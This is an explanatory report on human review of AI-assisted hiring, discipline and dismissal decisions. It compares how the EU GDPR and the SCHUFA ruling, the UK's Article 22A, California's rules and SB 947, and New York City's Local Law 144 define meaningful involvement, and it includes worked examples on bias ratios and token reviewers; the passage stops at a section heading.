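# Human oversight of AI-assisted employment decisions, and why outsourced decisions can attract more scrutiny

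## How AI enters employment decisions and who reviews them

Employers have long used software to store applications and staff records, and many now also use it to judge the people in those records. An automated decision system is software that produces a score, ranking, classification or recommendation about a person, which the employer uses to help make a decision or treats as the decision itself. The employer usually also names a reviewer, a person who examines the output before or after it takes effect. Some reviewers read the whole file and overrule the software when they disagree with it, while others reject several hundred people whose files they have barely looked at.

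Some laws in the European Union, the United Kingdom and parts of the United States depend on whether a person took a real part in an employment decision. That involvement also affects who has to answer for a bad outcome. An employer that relies on a software company's assessment of applicants can attract more attention from regulators and courts, even if it expected to pass on some of the responsibility. Applicants may also never learn how the tool scored them.

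### The stages at which software acts

*Resume-ing Control* (Surati, Bellini and Black, 2026) divides recruitment into job design, sourcing, screening, interviewing and the offer. It draws on interviews with 22 US recruiters in late 2025 about generative AI, software that writes and summarises text. Some of these recruiters used it before anyone had applied. One director of recruitment had Google's Gemini transcribe his conversation with a hiring manager and turn it into interview questions and scoring rubrics, which he then used with little editing. The rubrics became the standard for judging every later candidate. A person can intervene at this stage by rewriting the rubric, but this happens before there are any candidates and may not seem like a hiring decision to anyone.

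Sourcing is the search for people who might suit a job. At Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal and recruitment agency, a model uses the text of a job posting and a CV to predict how well the two match. The recruiter then sees a list of the best matches from a database of more than 180,000 CVs, with names, photos, birth dates and gender masked. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) describes how the recruiter may work through the list and add candidates by hand, or skip the list and search alone. On average, a recruiter contacts about 23 people per job. The recruiter can intervene at any point, but only over CVs that the list or a search brings up, so there is no rejection to review for anyone else in the database.

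Screening tools sort the people who have applied. The fullest recent account is *Recruitment rewired*, by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, which gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. The employers volunteered, so the evidence is a better guide to how the tools work in practice than to how common they are. According to the ICO's *Key findings*, employers used the tools mainly for jobs that draw many applicants and for graduate or early-career roles, where CVs show little experience. In one of the ICO's examples, a company receives about 10,000 applications for 100 places.

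At this stage, the tool assesses CVs, written answers, psychometric tests and computer games that measure behaviour. It usually produces a suitability score, a number or colour that shows how well the candidate fits the job. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* explains that the recruiter sets weights for the qualities the role needs, such as adaptability, and the tool applies them to every candidate. Some employers also begin with yes/no "kill questions", such as whether the candidate has the right to work in the UK. The ICO does not count the result as a decision, because the software enforces a fixed rule without evaluating anything.

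Sometimes a hiring manager can check an applicant's AI-generated score, typically on a dashboard, and intervene before the applicant is rejected. But the ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) warns applicants that a score below a set threshold may lead to rejection before a recruiter can look at the application. A person then gets involved only if the applicant contests the result.

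At the interview stage, the software uses written answers or transcripts of live and video interviews to produce competency scores or a summary. Some tools also assess the language and tone of a candidate's speech to predict a personality type, though the ICO saw no employer using biometric data to detect emotion. A reviewer could check any of these outputs against the recording. But one recruiter told Surati and colleagues that he pasted AI summaries into the file for the hiring manager, and that hardly anyone went back to the transcripts.

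Employers can also use this kind of software to track people's work after hiring them. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, uses the term algorithmic management for tools that fully or partly automate what managers used to do, and its employer survey lists 15 uses. Monitoring tools record working time, speed, location, signs of fatigue, and the content or tone of calls and emails. Evaluation tools set targets, keep performance leaderboards, and reward or sanction workers. The list has no separate entry for promotion, and the closest uses are rewards and leaderboards. If a manager draws up a promotion shortlist from a leaderboard, the software has done the screening, even if people discuss the candidates afterward.

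Firms seem most hesitant to use AI for discipline and dismissal. Across OECD countries, 14% of managers reported tools that sanction poor performance, against 23% for tools that reward good performance. These tools use monitoring records and performance ratings to produce a warning flag or a place on a list. A manager or personnel officer can step in before a flag becomes a sanction. According to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026), Governor Gavin Newsom has signed SB 947, which bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to fire or discipline someone. Where a system assists in the decision, a person must oversee and verify it, and the employer must tell the worker.

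### How common these systems are

Estimates range from about a seventh of firms to nine in ten, mostly because the surveys ask different people about different things.

The best US figures on AI use in general come from the Census Bureau. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18% of firms used AI in some business function between November 2025 and January 2026, based on answers from about 117,000 businesses, a response rate of around 10%. Weighting each firm by its number of employees raises the figure to 32%, since large firms use AI more. Among firms that had adopted AI, the most common uses were sales and marketing, business strategy, and IT, so the 18% does not measure AI use in hiring. It is also hard to compare with earlier years because, as the Federal Reserve (2026) notes, the Census question covered only AI used in producing goods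 or services until November 2025.

The OECD's figures are far higher. It surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries, and 90% of those in the United States said their firm had at least one algorithmic management tool. The average for France, Germany, Italy and Spain was 79%, and the figure for Japan was 40%. But the definition includes software that allocates shifts or logs hours, whether or not it uses AI. The figure for tools that evaluate workers, which are closer to this report's subject, was 35% in the four European countries.

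European statistics have the same problem of definition. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), cites two surveys from 2024. One found that algorithmic management affected 42.3% of EU workers, and the other found that only 14.5% of firms used it. Both can be right, because the first figure is a share of workers and the second a share of firms, and the questions were worded differently. EPRS adds that most current uses assist managers rather than fully automate their decisions.

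The most widely circulated figures come from companies that sell to recruiters or jobseekers. In MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut*, a March 2026 online poll of 1,000 US human resources employees, 73% said they used AI in hiring decisions. Several respondents could work for the same employer, so this is not the share of employers that use AI. For the UK, the ICO cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 personnel and recruitment professionals said they automated rejections entirely.

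### Two kinds of delegation

"Outsourced" can mean that an employer has handed a judgment from a person to a machine, or from its own staff to an outside company. Modern screening often does both at once. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the employer sends applications to a vendor (the company that builds or runs the tool), the vendor's models assess them, and the employer gets back a label of "recommend" or "do not recommend".

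Employers can use AI and outside vendors separately. Several of the recruiters whom Surati and colleagues interviewed used AI tools internal to their own companies. In a pending lawsuit reported by ITPro, current and former Meta employees allege that the company used its own AI systems, along with keystroke monitoring and dashboards of AI usage, to score staff and choose whom to lay off. No court has found these allegations true.

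An employer can also outsource recruitment without AI by engaging an agency whose staff read the CVs themselves, a practice older than computers. At Jobindex, the use of AI varies from one job to the next. The client always delegates to an outside firm, but it also delegates to a machine when the recruiter works from the model's list of recommended candidates instead of searching by hand.

Delegation to a machine and delegation to a vendor go wrong in different ways. With a machine, the concern is whether anyone examined the individual case. An employer that builds its own tool has full access to its workings but may still have nobody reading the rejected files. With a vendor, the concern is who can find out how the judgment was made and who is responsible for it. A careful agency may read every file and tell its client nothing about how it chose. Here, "outsourced decision" means any decision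 whose substance the employer has handed to a machine, a vendor, or both.

### Why anyone asks for a human reviewer

The most obvious reason for human review is that the software makes mistakes. The office of Jerry McNerney, the state senator who introduced SB 947, cited workplace monitoring products that had led to people losing their jobs by mistake. A reviewer can catch such a mistake only if they have something to compare the output against. In the ICO's example of adequate review, the recruiter goes through every candidate's score, profile and answers, and also has their CVs available.

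A second purpose of human review is to give applicants reasons. A rejected applicant can do little with a score of 41. Someone who has read her file can tell her which requirement she missed, so that she can dispute the finding or work to meet the requirement. Yet 27% of managers using algorithmic management tools told the OECD that they had trouble following the logic of the output themselves.

People also ask for human review because a scoring rule applies the same criteria to everyone, including those whose circumstances it does not fit. The Meta plaintiffs say the company's system disadvantaged workers on maternity or disability leave. A tool that counts activity would give someone on leave a low score, but a manager who knows about the leave can disregard it.

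Finally, there should be someone to hold to account. Unclear accountability for wrong decisions was the concern managers raised most often in the OECD survey, at 28%. The ICO's *Automated decision-making and profiling for recruitment and selection* makes clear that, under UK data protection law, the organisation stays responsible for what its system does with applicants' data. Naming a reviewer means that an identifiable person inside the firm also answers for it.

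This last purpose, making someone answerable, is by far the easiest to serve because it only requires naming a responsible person, while correcting errors takes time and evidence. One recruiter told Surati and colleagues that she could pass along "almost blindly" the 15% of candidates an AI agent had approved, and that she still felt in control because she remained responsible. She probably was responsible, but it is unclear whether she was reviewing anything.

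### An example: 1,000 applications

Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications for a job. A vendor's tool marks 150 green, 250 amber and 600 red. One manager reads the green files, looks into some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The numbers are invented, but the pattern follows a case study that the ICO based on what it saw at real employers.

The manager's approach is understandable because it saves about 70 hours, which is why the employer bought the tool. If a careful reading takes five minutes, reading all 1,000 files would take about 83 hours. Reading only the green ones takes 12.5 hours, and spending five seconds on each red file adds 50 minutes.

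The saving makes some errors much harder to notice than others. If the tool marks an unsuitable person green, the manager finds out on reading the file and loses only five minutes. But almost nothing in the process will reveal that a suitable person was marked red. If the tool is wrong about one red file in twenty, 30 suitable people are rejected, and the manager won't notice this from using the tool because almost all the files they read are green.

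The errors may also fall unevenly across groups. Adverse impact, also known as disparate impact, is a markedly lower selection rate for one protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. US practice flags it with the four-fifths rule: a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the rate for the group with the highest one. Say that 600 of the applicants are men and 400 are women, and that the green files belong to 105 men and 45 women. If only green candidates go forward, then

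- men's selection rate = 105 ÷ 600 = 17.5%
- women's selection rate = 45 ÷ 400 = 11.25%
- ratio = 11.25 ÷ 17.5 ≈ 0.64

The ratio is well under 0.80, so the rule flags the tool's output. With the men's rate unchanged, the tool would have had to rate 56 women green for the ratio to reach 0.80.

Whether the tool is flagged depends on what counts as selection. If the amber group contains 145 men and 105 women, and the employer sends amber candidates forward too, the selection rates become 41.7% and 37.5%. The ratio rises to 0.90 and the flag disappears, though the tool has not changed. Pooling different jobs can have the same effect. Researchers writing for Stanford HAI examined 4 million applications that a single vendor's tool had assessed for 150 employers. The recommendations showed no adverse impact when pooled, but the job-by-job analysis found that 26% of Black applicants had applied for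 a position where the tool's recommendations failed the four-fifths test for their group. Kaya and Bogers call the 80% line a rule of thumb, and a ratio below it is best treated as a reason to investigate.

A manager who read the red files properly might notice some of this, but automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of examining the case oneself, makes that less likely. The manager in the example always sees a red file with its colour attached, and has 599 others to get through. In the ICO's version, the manager had been trained to review all the scores but still only glanced at the red candidates. The regulator calls this rubber-stamping and classes those rejections as solely automated, even though a person made the final click.

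## When human involvement takes a decision outside the rules on automated decisions

The manager's five-second glance matters in law because many rules on automated decisions apply only when no person has really taken part. An employer can stay outside those rules if its manager examines the files. If the manager only clicks through them, the employer may have to warn applicants about the tool, explain the result, let them contest it, or stop using the tool that way. As LOTI, a London public-sector innovation body, and the law firm Shoosmiths point out in *Humans in the lead* (2026), human review can also be a duty in itself. But an employer first has to know whether the rules on automated decisions apply, and the tests differ between the EU, the UK, California and New York City.

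### "Solely" in the EU's GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. The regulation's preamble gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention", so there is little doubt that rejecting a job applicant is serious enough to count. For an employer, most of the argument is about whether the decision was based "solely" on automated processing.

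On a literal reading of "solely automated", one click by an employee would be enough to take a decision outside the rules. Ireland's Data Protection Commission tells the public in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* that processing is automated when it happens "without human intervention". That wording leaves open how much intervention is enough. The EU's data protection authorities rejected the literal reading in joint guidelines in 2018. They said that oversight must be more than a token gesture and that the person doing it must have the authority and competence to change the decision. That person should also consider all the relevant data.

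In a Dutch case, Uber deactivated the accounts of four drivers whom its systems had flagged for suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that the court found Uber had failed to demonstrate meaningful human intervention for three of the four. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. The company had to prove that the review was real, and showing that it employed reviewers was not enough.

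If a decision is solely automated, the employer needs one of three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the employer must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The 2018 guidelines accept that a firm with tens of thousands of applications may need to sift them automatically before drawing up a shortlist. An employer with 1,000 applications would find that harder to argue, since one person could read them in about two weeks.

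### When the score is itself the decision

Article 22 seems to be written for cases where one organisation both runs the software and makes the decision, but in recruitment a vendor often produces the score and the employer sends the rejection. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with the same arrangement for consumer credit in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved.

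A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. It disclosed her score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse sided with SCHUFA, and she appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the CJEU.

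The Wiesbaden court worried about a gap in the law. If only the bank made a "decision", SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how the scoring worked.

The CJEU closed the gap by treating the score as a decision. Its reasoning had three steps, one for each condition in Article 22(1):

- There must be a decision. The Court read the word broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.
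- The decision must rest solely on automated processing. The score did, since SCHUFA's software calculated it.
- It must have a legal or similarly significant effect. Here the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases".

When a third party "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is already an automated decision. The Court said that treating it as only preparation would risk circumventing Article 22. It also read Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

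The judgment is about credit, and the Court has not yet extended it to hiring, but doing so would be a small step. A vendor that returns "do not recommend" to an employer is in roughly the same position as SCHUFA, and the GDPR's preamble mentions online recruitment alongside online credit. Bristows, a law firm, notes in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* that the ruling brings service providers that generate a score within Article 22. Lölfing and Boardman report in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that Hamburg's data protection authority took the view that the ruling can apply to AI decision systems generally.

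The ruling's reach depends on what "strongly" means, and the Court gave no percentage. According to a 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, a legal blog, nobody disputed that the scores were automated, but it was less clear that a score could be a decision. The Court settled this by relying on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders behaved. An employer could try to argue that it behaves differently. For example, if half of the candidates its tool scores as amber reach an interview, an amber score does not determine much.

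SCHUFA also changes where to look for human involvement. In the ordinary reading of Article 22, a careful manager at the employer makes the decision a human one. If the vendor's score is the decision, the manager becomes involved only after it has been made. The manager's work still matters, because it may show that the employer does not draw strongly on the score. Inviting 60 of the 600 red candidates to interview is good evidence of that. A manager who reads all 600 files carefully and agrees with the tool every time probably should not count as drawing strongly on the score either, but the results look exactly like rubber-stamping, so the employer would need records of the manager's reasons to prove otherwise.

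If a suitability score counts as a decision under Article 22, a rejected applicant could also ask for an explanation of how it was reached. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes a later case from Austria, in which a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because she had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025 the CJEU held that such a customer is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

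### Whether the EU has changed Article 22

As of December 2026, Article 22 still has its original wording. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law, but the package has not yet become law.

The Commission's proposal would change the contract exception. At present, if a person could have made the decision just as well, a court may find that automation was not necessary. Under the proposal, Turki reports, a human alternative would no longer be enough by itself to show this. In a study for the European Trade Union Institute, Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the proposed wording to the Uber case and concluded that Uber would have been in a stronger position. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal would move Article 22 away from being a prohibition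 with limited exceptions. The threshold, "based solely on automated processing", would stay. Article 22 would therefore still cover an employer with a token reviewer, but the employer would find it easier to justify the automated decision.

The member states may not want even that. In *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), published in March, EDRi welcomed a compromise text from the Council, which represents the member states' governments. The text appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. But a first draft is weak evidence of the Council's final view, and its presidency had presented five compromise texts by June, according to the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026). The Council announced its agreed position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times, in *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but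 raise privacy concerns*, lists changes on research, cookies and incident reporting, among others, but does not mention Article 22. Negotiations with Parliament cannot start until it has agreed its own position, and it was still discussing the package in mid-November.

Another part of the Commission's proposed package could matter more to applicants. It could let employers resist a request for personal data if the worker wants it for something other than data protection, such as evidence for an employment dispute. An applicant who suspects that nobody read her file has few ways to find out besides making such a request.

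### "Meaningful" in the UK's Article 22A

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with four new articles, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Act makes explicit what EU regulators had to read into the word "solely".

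Article 22A does not define "meaningful", but anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person, such as their performance at work. Scoring a candidate's suitability is a clear example. The more a rejection rests on the score, the harder it is for the employer to say that a person was meaningfully involved. The government can also make regulations on which kinds of case do or do not count as meaningful involvement, so a minister could decide, subject to a vote in Parliament, whether a quick glance at a dashboard counts.

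The same section of the Act contains a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A reviewer who could override decisions but never did would satisfy this test. Parliament could have applied the same test to employers but chose different words, which is a good argument for reading "meaningful" strictly.

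The consequences of falling inside the rule are lighter than in the EU. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". An employer may now reject applicants automatically if it tells them about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. The new rules do not apply to decisions made before 5 February 2026. On 31 March, the ICO opened a consultation on guidance to match the new rules.

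UK law is less clear on whether a vendor's score can itself be the decision. UK courts may consider SCHUFA but do not have to follow it, because the judgment came after the Brexit transition period ended. The question may matter less for UK employers, because the safeguards cover significant decisions taken "by or on behalf of" the organisation responsible for the data, so an employer can't avoid them by saying that the vendor decided.

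### California's three conditions

California's privacy regulator finalised its regulations on automated decision-making technology in September 2025. Employers that already use the technology for significant decisions, which include hiring, promotion, pay and dismissal, must comply from January 2027. The rules cover businesses subject to the state's consumer privacy law, so they leave out many small employers.

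The regulations apply to technology that replaces human decision-making or "substantially" replaces it, and they define the second as using the output to make a decision without human involvement. They then say what human involvement requires. The reviewer must

- know how to interpret the tool's output and use it to make the decision,
- review and analyse the output together with any other information relevant to the decision, and
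- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The reviewer has to meet all three conditions. A senior manager with full authority fails if she does not know what a score of 41 means, and a well-trained recruiter who studies every score fails if only his boss can reverse a rejection. Employers will probably fail the second condition most often, because only that one takes time for every applicant.

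This is the most precise of the four tests, though it is narrower than the regulator first intended. A 2024 draft also covered tools that "substantially facilitate" a human decision, for instance by producing a score that a reviewer treats as a primary factor. The regulator dropped that wording in 2025. The final rules don't cover a manager who reads the CV, gives the score the most weight and then decides, although the draft would have.

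An employer covered by the rules must notify applicants before it uses the technology and explain on request how it reached a decision about them. It must also let people opt out, though exceptions include employers that offer an appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. An employer can therefore avoid the rules through human review before the decision, or avoid only the opt-out requirement by offering that review afterwards. With no enforcement record yet, it is not clear which option employers prefer or how much analysis the regulator will expect.

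### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated employment decision tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for race and sex bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates who live in the city. The law doesn't require them to provide a human reviewer or to stop using a tool with poor audit results.

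The law covers tools whose score, classification or recommendation serves to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decision-making. "Substantially assist" sounds broad, and an ordinary reader might think that it covers any score that a recruiter takes seriously. The city's consumer and worker protection department, which enforces the law, defined the phrase far more narrowly. Under its rules, a tool qualifies only if the employer

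- relies solely on the output and considers nothing else,
- gives the output more weight than any other single criterion, or
- uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's judgment.

Suppose an employer says that it gives the tool's score 40% of the weight, a recruiter's reading of the CV 40%, and the applicant's availability 20%. The score does not outweigh every other criterion, so the law does not cover the tool on that ground. If the score counted for 41% and the CV for 39%, the law would cover it. Few recruiters could honestly say which of these splits matches what they do. The employer decides how to describe the weighting, and it has no duty to publish its reasons if it concludes that the law does not apply.

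For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required disclosures at 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Some of the other employers may have used no such tool, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition, so the missing disclosures do not prove that they broke the law. An outsider cannot tell these employers apart from those that ignored their duties, a situation the researchers called "null compliance".

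The researchers also found that nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, the line used in the four-fifths rule. The tools may have been fair, but an employer that sees a ratio of 0.64 has a strong reason to decide that its recruiters influence decisions more than the tool does, and that it therefore need not publish the audit. If enough employers did this, the published ratios would be high even if many tools had low ones. The study cannot show how often this happened, though the researchers thought employers' discretion might explain the pattern.

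Groves, Metcalf and colleagues reached a similar view in *Auditing Work* (2024), based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners. They concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime, partly because it did not clearly define the tools it covered or who counted as an independent auditor. Auditors, vendors and employers had to work out these definitions for themselves.

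The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined enforcement in a report published in December 2025. The city department had received only two complaints about these tools in two years. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 helpline were misdirected and never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

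The low number of complaints is weak evidence of how well employers complied, because the department mostly waited for complaints and an applicant who never received a notice would have no reason to make one. The gap between one case and 17 is harder to dismiss, although the auditors called the 17 potential violations and nobody had adjudicated them.

### The 1,000 applications under the four tests

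Suppose the manager in the earlier example opened 100 of the 250 amber files and rejected the other 150 unread. The table assumes the employer is large enough for each law to cover it.

| Test | Green (150) | Amber (250) | Red (600) | If the rule applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 22(1) | Outside if the manager makes the choice | 100 probably outside, 150 inside | Inside, and the vendor's label may itself be the decision | Prohibited unless an exception applies |
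| UK, Article 22A | Outside | 100 probably outside, 150 inside | Inside | Allowed with safeguards, with limits on sensitive data |
| California | Outside if the manager meets all three conditions | 100 probably outside, 150 inside | Inside, because the manager analysed nothing | Notice, explanation, and an opt-out or appeal |
| New York City | Depends on the weight given to the tool | Same answer as for green | Same answer as for green | Bias audit, published summary and notice |

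On these assumptions, the 750 red candidates out of 1,000 applicants received a solely automated rejection, and the result is much the same under the EU, UK and California tests. The manager may have been trained and had full authority to overturn any of these rejections, but five seconds is not enough time to examine a file. In the UK, the employer could still reject candidates this way if it told them and gave them a way to contest the result, but in the EU it would first have to show that rejecting them automatically was necessary, or find another exception.

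The manager read the green candidates' files, so rejecting one of them is a human decision. But the tool had already separated them from the red candidates, so the manager never had to choose between the two groups. SCHUFA comes closer to addressing this problem than the other tests do, because under it the sorting can itself be a decision.

New York City's test differs because it applies to the tool as a whole, not to each applicant. If the employer gave the colours more weight than anything else, it needed a bias audit before using the tool on any of the 1,000 applicants, including those whose files the manager read carefully. The colour almost entirely decided the outcome for red candidates, so the tool ought to qualify. But the employer might argue that the colour was only one factor among several, because the manager relied mainly on CVs for the green and amber candidates. If that argument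 were accepted, the tool would not need an audit, and the ratio of 0.64 between women's and men's selection rates would stay unpublished.

### The reward for adding a token reviewer

Critics object that these thresholds reward employers for adding a person who does nothing useful. Reading the 600 red files carefully would take 50 hours, while glancing at them would take 50 minutes. If a glance is enough to escape the rules, an employer can avoid them with less than an hour of a manager's time. Applicants are then worse off than under open automation, because their files are examined no better and they lose the notice and the right to contest.

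However, a strict reading of "meaningful" removes the reward for a token review. If the 50 minutes do not count, the employer gains nothing from them and must either read the files or accept the duties on automated decisions. Accepting the duties need not take much time. If 5% of the red candidates in the UK contested their rejection, a reviewer would have 30 files to read, which would take two and a half hours at five minutes each. An employer in that position has little reason to pretend that its review was meaningful. The temptation is stronger in the EU, where admitting that a decision was solely automated may mean admitting that it was unlawful.

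I find the reply convincing as a reading of the law.

It works less well as a prediction of what employers will do, because someone has to find out what the reviewer did. Uber lost on this point after its drivers sued and it had to produce evidence. In New York City, employers classified their own tools, and hardly anyone checked. A strict definition would have helped there, but an employer that doesn't expect to be questioned can ignore it about as easily as a loose one.

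Lawmakers can also attach duties to the tool whether or not a person makes the final decision. The EU AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of hiring systems that it classes as high-risk. LOTI and Shoosmiths note that in the UK, many automated decisions outside the special rules remain subject to human review and transparency obligations under other law. An employer can't avoid duties of this kind by adding a token reviewer.

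## What a required human review must consist of

The effect of a required human review depends heavily on when it happens. If someone checks the software's flag before it takes effect, the worker keeps her job in the meantime and does not have to know that software was involved. A review afterwards starts only when she asks for one, and by then she has lost the job or the chance of getting it. Checking every case in advance takes more of the employer's time, but a review on request leaves out people who do not know about it or see no point in asking.

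| Law | Decisions it covers | When the review happens | Applies from | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 947 | Discipline and dismissal that rest primarily on a system | Before | 1 July 2027 | Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Hiring and staff management with high-risk systems | While the system is in use | 2 December 2027 | National market surveillance authorities |
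| GDPR, Article 22(3) | Solely automated decisions under the contract or consent exception | Afterwards, on request | 25 May 2018 | Data protection authorities and courts |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | Solely automated significant decisions | Afterwards, on request | 5 February 2026 | ICO and courts |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Unfavourable decisions that a system materially influenced | Afterwards, on request | 1 January 2027 | State attorney general |
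| EU Platform Work Directive | Decisions about people who work through digital platforms | Both | National laws due by 2 December 2026 | Data protection and other national authorities |

Most of these duties are too new for courts to have interpreted them. The main exception is the GDPR, under which Uber and Ola drivers took cases to a Dutch appeal court.

### Corroboration under California's SB 947

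SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, sets an employer's duties by how heavily it relied on the software. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), bars an employer from relying "solely" on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies "primarily" on the system's output, it must direct a person to corroborate the decision. If it relies on the output less than that, these provisions do not require it to check the output or tell the employee about it.

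*Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), a press release from the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, described human verification as a requirement whenever an employer uses a system to assist in these decisions. The enacted text requires it only when the employer relies "primarily" on the system. It also leaves out hiring, so none of the 1,000 applicants in the earlier example would benefit.

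The act requires only that the reviewer be "a human" and sets no conditions on training or seniority. If the reviewer concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, or if the employer cannot corroborate it, the employer may not use it for the decision. The employer can still discipline the employee based on other evidence.

The reviewer may work from the data the system collected or used, or from "other relevant corroborating or supporting information". Examples in the statute include managers' evaluations, personnel files and witness interviews, all of them optional. One National Law Review article for employers quotes the provision but then advises that the reviewer must use the same information as the system, which would rule out the personnel file. Another gives the effective date as 1 January 2027, although the statute sets 1 July.

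An employer that relied primarily on a system must give the employee a separate written notice with the decision. The notice must name a contact and state that the employer relied primarily on a system, that a person reviewed the decision and corroborated the output, and that the employer may not retaliate against her for using her rights. She can then ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of her own data that the system used. The employer does not have to tell her what the reviewer looked at.

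All of this depends on the word "primarily", which the act does not define. Suppose a system recommends dismissal and the manager spends ten minutes talking to the employee's supervisor before agreeing. The employer could say the conversation mattered more than the recommendation. If it takes that view, it sends no notice, and the employee may never learn there was a recommendation to dispute.

The act tries to address this by shifting the burden of proof. Once someone shows that the employer used a system to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules on review and notice. That should encourage employers to keep records, though someone still has to discover first that a system was used.

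The provision also has a drafting problem. It applies where the employer used a system for a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", while the rest of the act refers to discipline and termination. "Deactivation" means cutting off a platform worker's account, and the marked-up versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that lawmakers removed the word elsewhere. An employer could argue that the burden does not shift when it dismisses someone for reasons other than discipline, though a court might well treat the wording as a mistake.

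The Labor Commissioner, who enforces California's employment laws, may investigate and issue citations. Public prosecutors can also sue. The civil penalty of $500 per violation is small compared with the cost of employing a reviewer, but prosecutors can also seek an injunction, punitive damages and legal fees. An earlier version would have let workers bring their own claims for damages, but an amendment removed this, according to CalMatters' marked-up text. The National Law Review predicts that some employees will instead try to sue under a California statute that lets workers seek Labor Code penalties on the state's behalf.

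### A flagged absentee who was on leave

Whether a reviewer finds a mistake can depend on which evidence they check. In an example from the National Law Review, software that reads timecards flags an employee for chronic absenteeism while she is on legally protected leave, such as leave for a serious illness. Suppose the software counted 14 missed shifts, 12 of them during her leave. A reviewer who checked only her timecards could miss the mistake.

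Suppose software flags an employee for missing 14 shifts. A reviewer who checks only her timecards will count the same 14 and agree with the software, because the timecards are accurate but don't show why she was away. If the reviewer also opens her personnel file, they will find approved leave for 12 of those shifts and see that the flag is misleading. The employer then can't use the flag against her, though it could still ask about the other two shifts.

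The first reviewer seems to have broken the law, though this is not obvious. The act permits corroboration with the data the system used, and he did that. But he has to corroborate the *decision*, and a decision to dismiss someone for absenteeism depends on more than how many shifts she missed. Otherwise, a reviewer could satisfy the act by repeating the software's arithmetic. The employer would have a legal problem under either reading, since the act separately prohibits using a system to violate employment law.

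If the first reviewer approves the dismissal, the employee can use the written notice to find out what happened. She can ask for a description of her data, see that the absences include her leave, and raise this with the contact person. By then she has already lost her job, and the act gives her no right to an internal appeal.

Sometimes a reviewer can correct an error using only the system's own data. *SB 947* (2026), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a company whose AI cameras penalised delivery drivers when other cars cut them off. Anyone who watched the recording could have seen what had happened. The absence flag is harder to correct this way because the timecards never contained the fact that clears the employee.

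### The veto of SB 7

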